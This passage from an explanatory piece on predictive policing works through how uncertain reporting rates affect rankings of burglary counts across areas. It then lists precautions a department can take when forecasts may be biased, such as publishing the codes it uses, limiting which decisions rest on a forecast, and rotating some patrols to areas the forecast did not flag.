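Taking logarithms doesn't help in choosing where to patrol, because it leaves the areas in the same order. An area with 36 recorded burglaries still ranks above one with 30.

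Pina-Sánchez and colleagues also recommend sensitivity analysis, which means checking how much a result changes under different assumptions about the error. This analysis is more useful for patrols. For example, three areas might have 80, 36 and 30 recorded burglaries, and a forecaster might be confident only that each area's reporting rate is between 40 and 60 percent. The true numbers could then be 133 to 200, 60 to 90, and 50 to 75. The first area has the most burglaries under any of these assumptions, but either of the others could be second. The department could patrol the first area all the time and alternate between the other two.

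Confidence in the ranking depends on the assumed range of reporting rates. If the rate could be as low as 15 percent in one area, even first place in the ranking would be uncertain. A forecaster who doesn't know the range should try several and report how wide it can get before the ranking changes.

### What a department can do without an estimate

Some precautions don't require an estimate of hidden crime. A department can publish the call types and priority codes used in each forecast, and state whether the data include officer-initiated records. The National Institute of Justice published its list of codes for the Portland challenge, and without it, outsiders couldn't have seen that the burglary category left out the plain burglary code. A department can also publish the dates when it changed its codes, opened a web form or replaced its dispatch system, so that analysts don't mistake a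 change in recording for a change in crime.

As another precaution, a department can limit which decisions it bases on a forecast. A map of likely burglary reports may be good enough for choosing where an officer parks for 15 minutes. It is a much weaker basis for closing a police station or cutting victim advocates in a district with few calls, since people there may need help but not call. A department can also forbid officers from treating someone as more suspicious for being inside a marked area. This would prevent some of the harm from a wrong forecast, whatever caused the error.

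A department could also reserve some of its effort for places that the forecast doesn't flag. New York's parks department is considering something similar for trees, with more inspections where residents report slowly. Extra patrols would be a poor equivalent for crime, because an officer driving past can't see last week's burglary. Asking residents at home about crimes against them would reveal more, if they were willing to talk to the visitor.

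If a department has enough officers to patrol 20 areas and rotates four of those patrols among areas the forecast did not mark, it can cover only 16 of the 20 areas with the highest forecasts. If the forecast was right, some crimes that patrols would have prevented will happen in the four areas left out.
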